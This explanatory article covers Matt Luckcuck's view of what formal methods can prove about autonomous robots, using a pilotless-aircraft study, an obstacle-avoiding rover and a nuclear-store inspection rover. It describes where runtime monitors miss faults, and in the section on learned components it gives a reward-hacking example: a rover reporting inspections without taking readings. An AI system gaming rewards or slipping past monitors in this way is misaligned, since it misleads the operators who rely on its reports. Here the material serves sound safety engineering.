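# Matt Luckcuck on what formal methods can and cannot guarantee about robot safety

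## What does a formal proof establish about a robot, and what does Luckcuck claim for it?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system should do and reasoning about whether it does. Software engineers have used them in industry for decades. Applying them to autonomous robots, whose software makes decisions without human control, is newer, and Matt Luckcuck is one of the people who have tried to explain what this can offer.

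Luckcuck is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Nottingham. After a doctorate at York, he worked at Liverpool and then Manchester for RAIN, a British research hub on robotics and AI in the nuclear industry. He helped write guidance with the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear regulator, on designing autonomous systems that engineers can verify. He then took a post at Maynooth University in Ireland, where he turned the requirements for an aircraft engine controller into formal statements. In 2019 he and Marie Farrell, a frequent co-author, founded the workshop on Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the field. Luckcuck's solo paper *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), published in a journal in 2021, set out five "recipes"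 for verifying parts of an autonomous system. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022; revised August 2026) described a way to verify robots whose software consists of many separate programs. Its main example is a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear waste store.

### Specification, verification and validation

A specification is a precise statement of the behaviour that a system, or one of its parts, must show. A property is a single statement to check, such as "the rover never enters this area". Precision matters because ordinary English can be read in more than one way. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, point out that someone reading "a robot should not collide with obstacles" could still think a collision acceptable if every alternative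 were worse. A logical formula avoids this ambiguity because any given behaviour either satisfies it or does not.

Formal proof is a form of verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether the system does what people need. Luckcuck uses the software engineer Barry Boehm's version of the distinction, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" If nobody wrote down that the rover must stay out of a contaminated corner, a proof that it meets its specification does not show that it will stay out.

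### How the three main methods work

Model checking is an automatic search. The engineer supplies a model, usually a list of the states the system can be in and the moves between them, and a property, usually written in a temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". The software starts from the initial state and tests the property in each state it reaches, following every branch where more than one thing could happen next. If it finds a violation, it stops and prints the sequence of steps that led there, so the engineer can reproduce the fault. If it runs out of states without finding one, the property holds throughout the model. Program model checkers skip the separate model and run the program itself in a controlled environment, pausing at each step to test the property.

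The number of possible states makes exhaustive checking difficult. Suppose a robot has ten components and each can be in ten states. Together they have 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible combinations. At a million combinations a second, searching them all would take almost three hours. With three more such components, it would take nearly four months. This growth is called state-space explosion, and it affects even modest robots. The survey by Luckcuck and colleagues cites a study of a domestic assistant robot in which checking each safety property took about 10,000 megabytes of memory. Engineers reduce the number of states by simplifying the model. In a swarm of identical robots, for example, it may be enough to count how many are in each state without tracking each robot individually.

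In theorem proving, a person derives the property from a description of the system by logical rules, usually with software that carries out many of the steps and checks all of them. For a robot that repeats a cycle of sensing and acting, the person typically finds a condition that is true at the start and proves that if it is true before a cycle, it is still true after the cycle. The condition is then true after any number of cycles, and if it implies the property, the property always holds. This method doesn't require searching through the states, so there can be infinitely many of them.

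Luckcuck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a project some of them had done on another inspection rover. Model checking could not handle the requirements on the rover's route planner for any map larger than a 4 × 4 grid. A proof-based method covered grids of every size, but the proof was about a simplified version of the planner, which may have reduced accuracy.

Runtime verification compares a running system, or the logs of earlier runs, with a formal specification. A tool called a monitor receives events from the robot, such as messages or changes in a variable, and checks each against the specification. When an event does not match, the monitor can log the failure, alert a person or, if the robot's architecture allows it, block the offending command. Because the monitor checks behaviour that has already occurred, it cannot guarantee how the robot will behave on a future run.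 It also uses memory and processor time that the robot may need.

Of the 63 papers at the core of the 2019 survey, 32 used model checking, 3 theorem proving and 3 runtime monitoring. Luckcuck and colleagues suspect that model checking is more popular for mostly practical reasons, since model checkers run automatically and the idea of looking at every state is easy to explain to someone without the mathematics, whereas theorem provers take specialist skill.

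### What follows from a successful proof

A test shows that the robot behaved correctly in the scenarios that somebody tried. A successful model check or proof goes much further. It shows that the property holds in every state the analysis covered, provided that the model matches the system and the stated assumptions hold. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification can show that a model has no bugs of the specified kind, but it "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". Runtime verification is also conditional, because its verdict is only as good as the events that reach the monitor.

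How much weight the "if" carries depends on the case. Two of the studies that Luckcuck cites show it well.

#### A pilotless aircraft and the Rules of the Air

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, describes a virtual prototype of a pilotless aircraft. A program named the Executive made high-level decisions, such as when to taxi or take avoiding action, while a separate flight control system operated the engine and control surfaces. The team wrote the Executive in a language whose basic elements are "beliefs", "goals" and "intentions". These terms are metaphors for stored facts and rules, but they make the reasons for a decision explicit, so a program model checker can inspect those reasons.

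The team then wrote twenty-three properties, based on the UK's Rules of the Air and on interviews with experts about good airmanship. One of them reads, in words:

*Always: if the Executive believes that there is an intruder aircraft, then eventually it believes that it is in the emergency-avoidance phase.*

This formula represents the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right, although it does not mention turning or direction. The team considered it adequate because, once the phase changes, a route planner calculates a right turn and the flight control system carries it out. The check assumed that both components worked correctly and that the sensors were always accurate. The result therefore covers every branch of the Executive's decision-making that the model allows, given correct information, but it does not establish that the aircraft will obey the rule.

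It also found a fault that simulated flights had missed. The Executive received a fuel reading at three points in a mission but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels and approve a route that the aircraft didn't have enough fuel to fly. The simulated aircraft had always carried enough fuel, so the error never mattered. The model checker reported the violation in less than six minutes. After the team added the missing deletion, the complete search took almost two hours. It covered only 365 new states, but the tool had to execute the real program to get from each state to the next.

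Webster and colleagues needed actual distances to check the rule that an aircraft must not fly within 500 feet of another, so they built a model that included positions and speeds. They checked a head-on encounter for every sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the rule held. But when they compared the model with a detailed flight simulator, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. The modelled aircraft had been changing direction instantly. With a realistic turning rate, the model's closest approach fell to 929 feet, and the rule still held when they checked it again. They could not have discovered the impossible turns from the first proof alone.

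#### A rover that avoids obstacles

The second study, *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013), proves a theorem about a ground rover. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer examined the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known navigation method that restricts the robot to movements from which it can stop in time. They described both the controller's decisions and the physics of the rover's motion in a logic designed for systems that combine the two.

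They first had to decide what "safe" means when other things move, since no robot can stop a vehicle from driving into it. Their basic answer is passive safety: if a collision happens at all, the rover was standing still. Let *v* be the rover's speed, *b* its braking power and *V* the highest speed of any obstacle. The rover needs a time of *v*/*b* to stop. In that time it travels *v*²/(2*b*), and an obstacle coming straight at it travels *Vv*/*b*. So the condition is that either the rover has stopped, or

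distance to the obstacle > *v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b*.

A rover moving at 2 metres per second that can lose 1 metre per second of speed each second, facing an obstacle that moves at up to 1 metre per second, needs more than 4 metres. The controller has to be stricter than this, because it makes decisions only at intervals and may be speeding up in between. If *A* is the greatest acceleration and *ε* the longest gap between decisions, the rover may choose a new movement only when the distance exceeds

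*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*) + *V*(*ε* + (*v* + *Aε*)/*b*).

With an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a gap of a tenth of a second, the 4 metres increase to about 4.6. When no new movement passes the test, the rover brakes along its current path, which an earlier test showed to be safe.

The theorem is that if the rover starts in a safe state, it stays in a safe state in every possible run of the model. Because the proof uses letters instead of particular numbers, it applies to slow and fast rovers, and to obstacles moving in any direction at speeds up to *V*. The team also proved a stronger version, in which the rover also leaves an approaching obstacle enough room to stop.

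Software carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically, a figure Luckcuck repeats. It fairly indicates how much tedium the tools remove, but may not show how much expertise they replace. Most of the manual steps were simple arithmetic, but people also had to supply the conditions that stay true from one cycle to the next, which Mitsch and colleagues describe as crucial.

The proof's assumptions are easy to see here because each has a letter. If an obstacle moves faster than *V*, or a wet floor weakens the brakes below *b*, the theorem no longer applies to the rover. The team could allow for some departures from these assumptions. If the rover knows its position only to within 10 centimetres, for instance, the controller adds 10 centimetres to the distance and the proof works again. The proof then requires only that the error never exceed 10 centimetres, not that positioning be perfect.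 The team says collisions are impossible "as long as the robot system fits to the model".

### Luckcuck's position between two myths

Anthony Hall published "Seven Myths of Formal Methods" in 1990, and Jonathan Bowen and Michael Hinchey added seven more in 1995. Luckcuck finds that myths "both supportive and critical" still get in the way decades later. They range from the belief that formal methods guarantee perfect software to the belief that formal methods are useless in practice.

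Luckcuck answers the charge that formal methods are useless by pointing to successful industrial projects and to research in which formal methods have dealt with problems specific to autonomous systems. These two kinds of evidence are not equally strong, because the industrial record concerns software in general, while the examples for robots are mostly research studies like the two above. One of those studied an aircraft that existed only in simulation, and the other studied an algorithm without a physical rover. Such studies refute the charge by showing that the methods can find real errors and prove non-trivial things about a robot's software, but they give little evidence of how often a company building robots would find the effort worthwhile. Luckcuck responds to the concern about effort by arguing that choosing a good model and good properties takes about as much skill as designing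 good tests or simulations. In his view, engineers can also concentrate on the components whose failure would do the most harm, rather than verify the whole robot, provided that those components can be analysed in this way.

Luckcuck also makes the more ambitious claim that engineers can check every decision a suitably designed program might make beforehand, which nobody can do with a human pilot or driver. He compares this to a driving test and thinks it would be a waste not to take the opportunity. Doing so means choosing, from the start of a project, decision-making software that people can inspect.

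Luckcuck is equally firm that formal methods are not perfect. In an article for the website of VALU3S, a European research project on verifying automated systems, he and Farrell call them "not a silver bullet", and in the 2021 paper he writes that they are "by no means, a panacea". He claims that they provide robust evidence that a system obeys its specification. He accepts that the specification may be wrong, that the model may differ from the code or from the environment the robot operates in, and that components which learn from data are hard to analyse, so engineers should also test, simulate and monitor the robot.

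## How can a proof succeed and the robot still do the wrong thing?

A robot can misbehave even after a successful proof if its specification is wrong or incomplete, or if the program it runs differs from the model. The rover study that Luckcuck and colleagues published in August 2026 contains examples of both problems. The team points out some of them, and comparing the study's requirements with its formulas reveals others.

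### The rover and its contracts

The rover is a Jackal, a small four-wheeled vehicle, in a 3D simulation of a nuclear waste store. It has to visit 12 numbered waypoints and measure the radiation at each. Waypoint 0 is the door, where decontamination takes place. The team set four requirements, slightly reworded here:

1. The robot should inspect each waypoint as long as the radiation there is not high ("red").
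2. The robot needs to inspect each waypoint at least once.
3. If the radiation at a waypoint is too high, the robot abandons the mission and returns to the entry point.
4. Eventually the robot has inspected every waypoint, or the mission has ended in failure because of high radiation.

The rover runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework in which a robot's software consists of separate programs, called nodes, that send each other messages. The team modelled the rover as four nodes and wrote a contract for each. A contract states that if a node's inputs meet an assumption, its outputs will meet a guarantee.

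| Node | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation: estimates the rover's position | None | It outputs exactly one position. |
| Navigation: drives the rover | There is exactly one estimated position. | It reports arrival at a place exactly when the Agent has ordered a move there and Localisation puts the rover there. |
| Radiation Sensor: measures radiation | The reading is zero or more. | After an order to inspect waypoint *i*, it reports *i* as inspected and labels the reading green (below 120), orange (120 to below 250) or red (250 and above). |
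| Agent: decides what to do next | The label is green, orange or red. | (a) At a waypoint not yet inspected, it orders an inspection of that waypoint. (b) After an inspection with a green label, it orders a move to the next waypoint, or to the door if there is none. (c) If the label is orange or red, or no waypoints remain, it orders a move to the door. |

Contracts allow engineers to verify each node separately and then chain the results. Suppose the output of node 1 is the input of node 2. Write *A* for an assumption, *G* for a guarantee and ◇ for "eventually". If

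*A*₁ ⇒ ◇*G*₁, *A*₂ ⇒ ◇*G*₂ and *G*₁ ⇒ *A*₂,

then *A*₁ ⇒ ◇*G*₂. In other words, if the first node's guarantee implies the second node's assumption, good input to the first eventually leads to good output from the second.

The Agent receives input from both Navigation and the Radiation Sensor, so the team used a version of the rule that joins two guarantees. The Radiation Sensor produces only the three labels that the Agent assumes. So if the rover has one valid position and the radiation reading is zero or more, the Agent's guarantee eventually holds. The team derived this by hand, and the rule assumes that each output remains available until the other arrives.

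Chaining shows that the contracts fit together. Whether each node keeps its contract is a separate matter, which the team checked node by node.

### The waypoint that a program could skip

The Agent is written in Gwendolen, a language built around beliefs and goals like the one Webster and colleagues used for their aircraft. The team checked it with a program model checker, whose property language copes badly with decimal coordinates and has no way to write "for every waypoint". The team therefore replaced coordinates with waypoint numbers and wrote out a separate property for each waypoint. For guarantee (a), the property for waypoint 4 amounts to this:

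*Always: if the Agent believes that it was going to waypoint 4 and that the move succeeded, and it does not believe that the radiation is dangerous or that it is heading for the door, then eventually its latest action is "inspect".*

The contract names the waypoint to inspect, but the program's action is just "inspect", so the translation dropped the waypoint number. A faulty program could reach waypoint 4, fail to inspect it, then drive on to waypoint 5 and inspect there. That inspection would satisfy the property for waypoint 5 and also the one for waypoint 4, which requires only an inspection at some later time. The model checker would report success even though nobody had a reading from waypoint 4.

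Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and checked a second version, which requires that the Agent eventually believes it has inspected the waypoint. The program can satisfy this because, after each successful move, it deletes the belief that it is going to the waypoint, performs "inspect", adds the belief that it has inspected that waypoint, and adopts the goal of inspecting the next one. A program that skipped waypoint 4 and never recorded an inspection there would now fail the check.

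But the belief is a stored fact that the program adds itself, so its presence shows that the program reached that step, not that the sensor took a reading. In the contracts, the Radiation Sensor reports that a waypoint has been inspected, while the check uses the Agent's own belief instead. If the order to inspect got lost on its way to the sensor, nothing in the rule would make the Agent wait for confirmation before adding the belief. A program that left out the inspection at waypoint 4 but still added the belief could pass both versions of the check.

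The second risk is small in this program. The same rule applies to every waypoint, and the order to inspect comes immediately before the belief, so readers of the code can see that they go together. This would be harder to see in a longer program. Evidence from outside the Agent, such as a sensor record, is needed to establish that an inspection took place.

### Comparing the requirements with the contracts

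The team warns that contracts "still require validation against the actual requirements of the system". Its own requirements and contracts show why.

Suppose the reading at waypoint 3 is 150, which is orange. Requirement 1 stops inspections only at red, so the rover should go on to waypoint 4. But guarantee (c) sends it to the door, and the model checker confirmed that the Agent obeys this guarantee. Nine waypoints would then go uninspected because of a medium reading. Such caution may be sensible in a nuclear store, but then requirement 1 needs to change. The proof does not show whether the requirement or the guarantee is right.

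The proof also doesn't show that the thresholds are right. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022), which uses a closely related simulation of a Jackal, describes its limit of 250 as an arbitrary number chosen for demonstration. Proving that a node labels 250 as red isn't evidence that 250 is dangerous or that 249 is tolerable.

The formula for guarantee (c) has a different problem. It requires that, for every number *i*, the Agent orders a move to the door if the label is orange or red, or if no waypoint has the number *i* + 1. But the formula doesn't connect *i* to the rover's location. Since there is no waypoint 13, the condition is always true for *i* = 12, and the formula, taken literally, requires the rover to head for the door all the time. The English description beside the formula gives the intended meaning, which the team used in the model checking, where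 the condition applies only when the rover is at waypoint 12. Chaining could not expose the error, because no other node's assumption depends on the Agent's orders. For the Radiation Sensor's assumption, the error is in the English. The formula correctly requires a reading of zero or more, but the description reads "less than or equal to 0".

Other problems come from what the specification leaves out. The simulation has no battery, and the team assumes that the rover has enough power for the whole mission. A real rover whose battery ran out between waypoints 7 and 8 would break requirement 4 without contradicting anything the team proved.

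Failed moves are another gap. If Navigation reports that it could not reach a waypoint, the Agent's program only logs the failure. The property for inspecting a waypoint applies only if the move there succeeded, so it still holds when the move fails. A rover that found the way to waypoint 5 blocked could stop with eight waypoints left. It would not have inspected them all, and the mission would not have ended because of radiation, so requirement 4 would fail.

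One way to look for missing requirements is to start from what could go wrong, though someone still has to think of each hazard. Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, did this for the other inspection rover mentioned earlier, whose route planner could be model-checked only on maps of up to 4 × 4 squares. They identified 25 hazards and derived requirements from them. A model checker verified one of these requirements, that the rover must not run out of battery, in under 20 seconds.

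### From the model to the code

Even if the specification is perfect, the proof may cover only a simplified version of the robot's software. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* that formal verification is usually feasible only on an abstraction of the system, while testing can use the code itself. Their paper presents an early version of the contract method that Luckcuck co-wrote.

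The Jackal's four nodes are an abstraction of a real system that has many more. The team merged related nodes. For example, the velocity controllers and a standard path-planning library became Navigation. The team's method also allows engineers to drop nodes that have no effect on the properties in question, or that come from libraries with a good record. This keeps the work manageable, but the result then depends on those libraries behaving as expected. Luckcuck notes in the 2021 paper that middleware such as ROS can also cause a failure.

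The proof for the Radiation Sensor is about a program of a few lines that the team wrote to model the node. The program outputs green if the reading is below 120, orange if it is at least 120 but below 250, and red otherwise. The team used Hoare logic, in which one states what is true before a program runs and works through each instruction to find what must be true afterwards. If the starting condition is a reading below 120, the first branch outputs green, and the program cannot take the other branches because they require a reading of at least 120.

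This reasoning is convincing, but it applies only to those few lines. If a programmer had typed 210 instead of 120 in the real node, the proof would still be valid and the rover would carry on after a reading of 150. Two descriptions of one component can easily diverge, as they do in the paper itself, where the full proofs in the appendix use thresholds of 10 and 20. This mismatch is harmless because the argument works with either pair.

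Someone also has to map the terms in the contracts to the messages that the ROS nodes exchange. The team gives rules for this, such as matching the text "red" to the value *red*. However, "there is no automatic connection between the contracts and the ROS program", and the verification assumes the mapping is correct. One rule matches numbers by their type and the order in which they appear. A message that listed the *y* coordinate before the *x* would fit that rule but give the wrong position. The monitors that check the contracts while the rover runs may catch some of these mismatches.

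Engineers accept such simplifications because they may get no result without them. Bourbouh and colleagues wanted to show that their rover would visit every reachable "heat point", a hotter-than-expected location on a square grid. Model checking took minutes on a 3 × 3 grid and hours on a 4 × 4 grid. On larger grids it had not finished after several days. It was slow because the checker had to unroll a loop between two components many times, and because the contracts referred to every location on the grid.

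The proof that covered every grid size used Event-B, a method for models built from sets. Its simplified planner treats each route as a set of grid squares. The proof shows that no route includes an obstacle and that the rover chooses the shortest of the routes the planner produces. It does not show that the rover visits every heat point, which remained unproved for grids larger than 4 × 4. The team also had to check by hand that the models in different tools described the same design.

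### Three partial remedies

#### Writing requirements in a structured language

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) helps engineers write clear requirements. An engineer writes each requirement, such as "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0", in restricted English with set places for the component, conditions, timing and required behaviour. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic and draws a diagram of its meaning, so the engineer can check whether it matches what they intended.

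*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes four projects that used FRET. For the aircraft engine controller, Collins Aerospace supplied 14 requirements in ordinary English. The researchers worked through these and 20 test cases with the company and produced 42 requirements in FRET. The company's engineers reviewed the new versions and, according to *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), cleared up ambiguities in the originals. In a project on a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages, monitors based on the FRET requirements revealed mistakes in those requirements.

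FRET has limits that matter for a case like the Jackal. It has no direct way to write "for every", so a rule about every waypoint needs a workaround. If the engineer leaves out the timing, FRET uses "eventually", the same loose timing that allowed an inspection at waypoint 5 to count for waypoint 4. Engineers can record that a detailed requirement supports a more general one, but FRET does not check this. Someone also still has to think to include a requirement about the battery.

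Even when a requirement is clear, the code still has to meet it. FRET can turn requirements into checks on a design in Simulink, a program in which engineers build systems as diagrams. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) explains that passing these checks means the diagram obeys the requirements. Showing that the software running on the engine obeys them is a further step. Farrell and colleagues found it hard even to attach the checks to their industrial partner's diagram, apparently because the diagram was so large. For several other verification tools, they had to translate the requirements by hand.

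#### Checking the code itself

The Jackal's Agent needed no separate model, because the model checker ran the program that controls the rover. This removes much of the gap between model and code for the node that makes the decisions. The check does not cover the other three nodes, and the result applies to a mission with 12 waypoints. Luckcuck adds that such checks assume the sensors are correct.

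Some proof tools work on program code, although Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) write in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* that theorem proving cannot be used directly on code, and count this ability as an advantage of model checking. Proving code correct can take considerable effort. At the 2022 VerifyThis contest, the organisers set a routine that reduces the number of points in a 3D image, taken from the rocket-grasping software. There were five tasks, and the best teams scored two out of five. They concentrated on showing that the routine used memory safely and always finished. No team proved that its output was a correct reduced version of the image.

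#### Generating code from the specification

Software can also generate a controller from a formal specification, which reduces the risk of hand-coding mistakes. *From Event-B to Verified C via HLL* (2016) describes deriving C code for a system that protects small three-wheeled rovers sharing a set of tracks, mainly by slowing them down. The model treats position, speed and deceleration as discrete values, with no decimal numbers. The C code inherits that simplification, so someone has to show separately that the rounding is safe on a real rover.

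The Jackal team has not reached this stage and leaves generating even the outline of a ROS node from a contract to future work. The team verified an alternative Agent in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, but a programmer would have to rewrite it by hand to run it as a ROS node. Farrell and colleagues call the step from specification to code "not trivial", because the parts of a robot often use different programming languages.

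Generated code can also reproduce a mistake in the specification. A generator given only the first version of the inspection property could produce a program that satisfies the property but skips waypoint 4. Luckcuck writes that with this approach, as with model checking, "designing the right specification is key".

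## What can be guaranteed when the surroundings are unpredictable or a component has learned its behaviour?

The proofs described so far cover software that people wrote, running in surroundings that people described in advance. But a robot can meet things that nobody described, and it can contain a component, such as an image classifier, that learned its behaviour from training data. In both cases, Luckcuck's advice is broadly that engineers should check the robot while it runs and give it something safe to do when a check fails.

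### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between engineers' design-time model of the environment and the environment the robot encounters. Luckcuck considers the environment arguably the biggest challenge external to the robot.

Researchers have often avoided the problem of unpredictable surroundings. In the 2019 survey, Luckcuck and colleagues describe studies that verified a robot's decisions but ignored its surroundings, and others that assumed the surroundings were fixed and known beforehand. That assumption can't hold for a robot whose job is to map an unknown building. In a third group of studies, a separate component turned sensor data into simple facts, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and researchers verified what the robot does with those facts. But the facts may be wrong, because sensors have blind spots and can interfere with each other.

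A more realistic model brings back state-space explosion, and Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2018 that attempts to narrow the reality gap often produce models too complex to verify. Even a bigger model doesn't cover every unexpected event. One team that modelled a domestic assistant robot gave the people around it random behaviour with set probabilities. A model checker can then explore many sequences of events, but only events to which somebody has assigned a probability, so the results don't cover a visitor's dog if nobody thought to include one.

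### Stopping when the world departs from the model

Luckcuck suggests keeping the model manageable and using runtime verification to check whether the world still matches it. In one of his examples, the developers of an autonomous vehicle used a model checker to show that it always keeps a safe distance from other vehicles in a modelled environment. This proof assumes that the surroundings behave as modelled, so a monitor compares the real environment with the model while the vehicle is operating. If another vehicle is closer than the safe distance, the autonomous vehicle enters a safe-stop mode.

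Luckcuck also says that a monitor is usually simpler than the robot, which makes it easier to analyse, and that it can often reuse the specification from the design-time proof. This saves a lot of work, because writing specifications is the bottleneck in most uses of formal methods. Farrell and colleagues argue that if a monitor restricts the robot to safe behaviour, only the monitor needs verifying. This is true only if the monitor's specification covers every dangerous situation, and Luckcuck and colleagues call capturing all of them "extremely difficult" in their 2019 survey.

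The stop also has to come early enough, because a monitor can correctly detect that the model no longer applies and still be too late to prevent a collision. The rover in the earlier example needs more than 4 metres to stop safely from 2 metres per second, provided that obstacles move at no more than 1 metre per second. Suppose an obstacle approaches at 2 metres per second, and the monitor first detects this at a distance of 5 metres. The rover needs two seconds and 2 metres to stop, and in that time the obstacle would cover 4 metres, so they collide about half a second before the rover would have come to rest.

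Engineers can allow for this by making the monitor react sooner, but then the robot will stop unnecessarily more often. A rover that stops whenever anything moves within 50 metres would be very safe, but it would inspect very little. Luckcuck and colleagues warn of robots so restricted that they are unusable in practice.

Monitors can also watch for differences between a model and the real software. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) does this for Autoware, an open-source software package for self-driving cars. The researchers proved guarantees about an abstract model, including that the vehicle makes progress towards its target. The monitor checks whether the real controller stays within set tolerances of that model. If it does throughout a stretch of driving, the vehicle should end up near its target waypoint. Wide tolerances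 are easier to meet but permit behaviour further from the model, so part of the experiment was to find out which tolerances the software meets in practice.

### What the nuclear rover's monitors can detect

The Jackal rover in the simulated nuclear store has a monitor for each node's contract, generated automatically by a tool called Vanda. Each monitor runs as an extra ROS node that reads the other nodes' messages and publishes a warning if a guarantee fails.

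The Agent kept its belief about its current waypoint inside its own program, where no monitor could read it, so Luckcuck and colleagues had to add code that published the belief as a message. The version of the monitoring software they used also covers only one of the ways ROS nodes communicate. It can't check requests that one node sends directly to another, although a newer version can.

The monitors check guarantees but not assumptions. The team reasons that most assumptions are either trivially true or repeat another node's guarantee, so checking them again would waste computing time. But some assumptions are about the environment, and no other node guarantees those.

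Suppose a faulty radiation sensor returns −5. This breaks the Radiation Sensor's assumption, but no monitor checks that assumption. The guarantee specifies labels only for readings of zero and above, so any label for −5 satisfies it. If the real node, like the team's model of it, labels everything below 120 green, the rover will drive on and no monitor will report a violation. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest adding monitors for environmental assumptions in future, which would detect the −5. They would not detect a sensor that returns 50 when the true level is 300, because 50 is a valid reading. To detect that error, the rover would need a second sensor or other independent evidence.

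The specification also limits what the monitor can check. For the Agent's guarantee about returning to the door, the team's printed monitor requires a move to the door whenever the label is not green. A garbled label therefore counts as danger, which is sensibly cautious. But the contract also requires the rover to return when no waypoints remain, and the printed formula omits this requirement.

#### The cost of monitoring

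To measure whether the monitors slowed the rover, the team timed its journey with and without them and averaged the results over 30 runs. In this scenario, the rover detected dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and went back to the door. The monitors made a negligible difference to the journey time, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to add monitors to a similar rover. But journey time is not a sensitive measure of the monitors' computing load, because a rover that spends most of its time driving can do some extra computing without arriving any later.

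The result also applies to monitors that only detect violations. In earlier tests, the same monitoring software added almost no overhead as long as it did not enforce correct behaviour. Enforcement is likely to add more because a message has to wait for the monitor's verdict before it goes on to its destination. How much the delay matters depends on the robot. Luckcuck and colleagues cite RoboSC, a tool that adds enforcing controllers to ROS programs. It makes the average control cycle about 957% longer, but that is an increase of only 33.5 microseconds.

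#### Predicting a violation

An ordinary monitor reports a violation after it has happened. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) tried to get earlier answers by giving the monitor a model of the rover. After each event, the monitor checks that the model allows the event, then checks the property against every future the model still permits. The monitor reports that the property is certain to hold if it holds in all of them, or certain to fail if it fails in all of them. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

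The team tested this on a version of the nuclear rover with five inspection waypoints. After a red reading, the monitor ruled out mission completion two events before the rover formally aborted. Eight events before the end of a mission without high radiation, it established that the rover would cover every waypoint. An operator could use such warnings to start planning a second visit.

They would not help much with a malfunction, though. When the rover ignored a red reading and carried on, the monitor gave no warning before it rejected the first illegal move, because its predictions assume that the rover obeys the model. Ferrando and colleagues state that the method does not anticipate physical or sensing failures that the model leaves out. Prediction can give earlier warnings, but it brings back the reality gap between the model and the real world.

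Monitoring also gets slower as models grow. On the rover, it took 1.84 milliseconds per event. On artificial models with densely connected states, the time rose from about 0.3 milliseconds with 10 states to about 0.7 seconds with 200, after six and a half minutes of preparation. A vehicle in traffic could not wait that long for each answer. The team attributes the slowness to its current implementation and thinks a faster one could replace it.

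### Components that learn

Luckcuck divides AI into two broad kinds. Symbolic AI, such as the rover's Agent, uses explicit statements and rules. Sub-symbolic AI, which includes neural networks, builds its knowledge from large amounts of data. It suits problems such as recognising objects in images, where people can do the task but can't write down how.

That advantage also makes verification hard. A neural network's behaviour depends on many numbers set during training, and no line of the program defines a bicycle. No one can write an exact specification of which arrangements of pixels show one, either. Researchers therefore tend to check narrower properties, commonly that two images which look identical to a person should receive the same label. This check is useful, but a network could pass it by giving both images the same wrong label. Luckcuck advises anyone who presents such results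 as safety evidence to be clear about how they defined correctness.

Luckcuck lists three ways learned components go wrong, drawing on work by Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner. In over-fitting, the component matches its training data too closely and becomes unreliable on anything else. A component may also meet a rare case absent from its training data, which he calls a "black swan". Reward hacking happens when a component trained by rewards finds a way to earn them that its designers did not intend. For instance, a rover rewarded for every waypoint it reports as inspected might learn to send reports without taking readings.

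Luckcuck expects many robots to need both symbolic and learned AI, since writing rules by hand takes effort and is difficult for some problems. He recommends making high-level decisions symbolic, so that engineers can verify them. He would use learned components for jobs that rules do badly, but would not let them control the motors directly.

#### Governors and shields

Luckcuck would place a governor between the learned component and the rest of the robot to keep the component's output within a specified safe range. The name comes from the mechanical devices that keep an engine's speed within limits. A governor may simply enforce a minimum confidence level, or it may follow the output over time. Either way, the robot's architecture must let the governor block a bad output before other components act on it.

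Luckcuck's example is a driverless car whose classifier is reliable on clear views of cars, bicycles and pedestrians. When somebody pushes a bicycle across the road, a kind of scene the classifier was not trained on, its output switches between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". The governor doesn't need the correct label. If the output has not settled within a set time, the governor makes the car slow down and prepare to stop, as one would expect of a human driver.

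Engineers can build governors in several ways. The monitoring software on the nuclear rover can drop messages that break a specification, so it could keep a doubtful classification from reaching the Agent. A shield replaces the unsafe output with a safe one. Software generates the shield from a safety property, using a method that guarantees the shield will enforce that property. In the older Simplex architecture, which Luckcuck and colleagues describe in the 2019 survey, an unverified controller normally drives the robot, but a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller if it determines that the first is about to violate a safety property.

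All of these replace proofs about the learned component with proofs about something simpler. Luckcuck acknowledges that an ordinary software governor would also need verifying and would raise similar problems, so he recommends building one from a formal specification. That seems right, because engineers can state a rule like "slow down if the answer has not settled" exactly and prove that a small program obeys it, whereas nobody can do this for "recognise every pedestrian".

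But the proof then covers much less. A governor catches only errors that are described in its specification and detectable from its inputs. The bicycle governor reacts when the classifier keeps changing its answer. If the classifier answered "plastic bag" from the start and never changed, the governor would let the answer through, and if the classifier detected nothing, there would be no changing answer to react to. The time limit also needs justifying. At 50 kilometres an hour a car travels about 14 metres every second, so a one-second limit could use up much of the distance available for braking.

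A governor is therefore much stronger if it has its own sensor to measure the distance to the nearest object. It can then stop the car whatever the classifier outputs, because a car should not hit a pedestrian, a bicycle or most other solid objects. A governor that receives only the classifier's answers can't detect when a confident answer is wrong.

### Robots that run on one learned model

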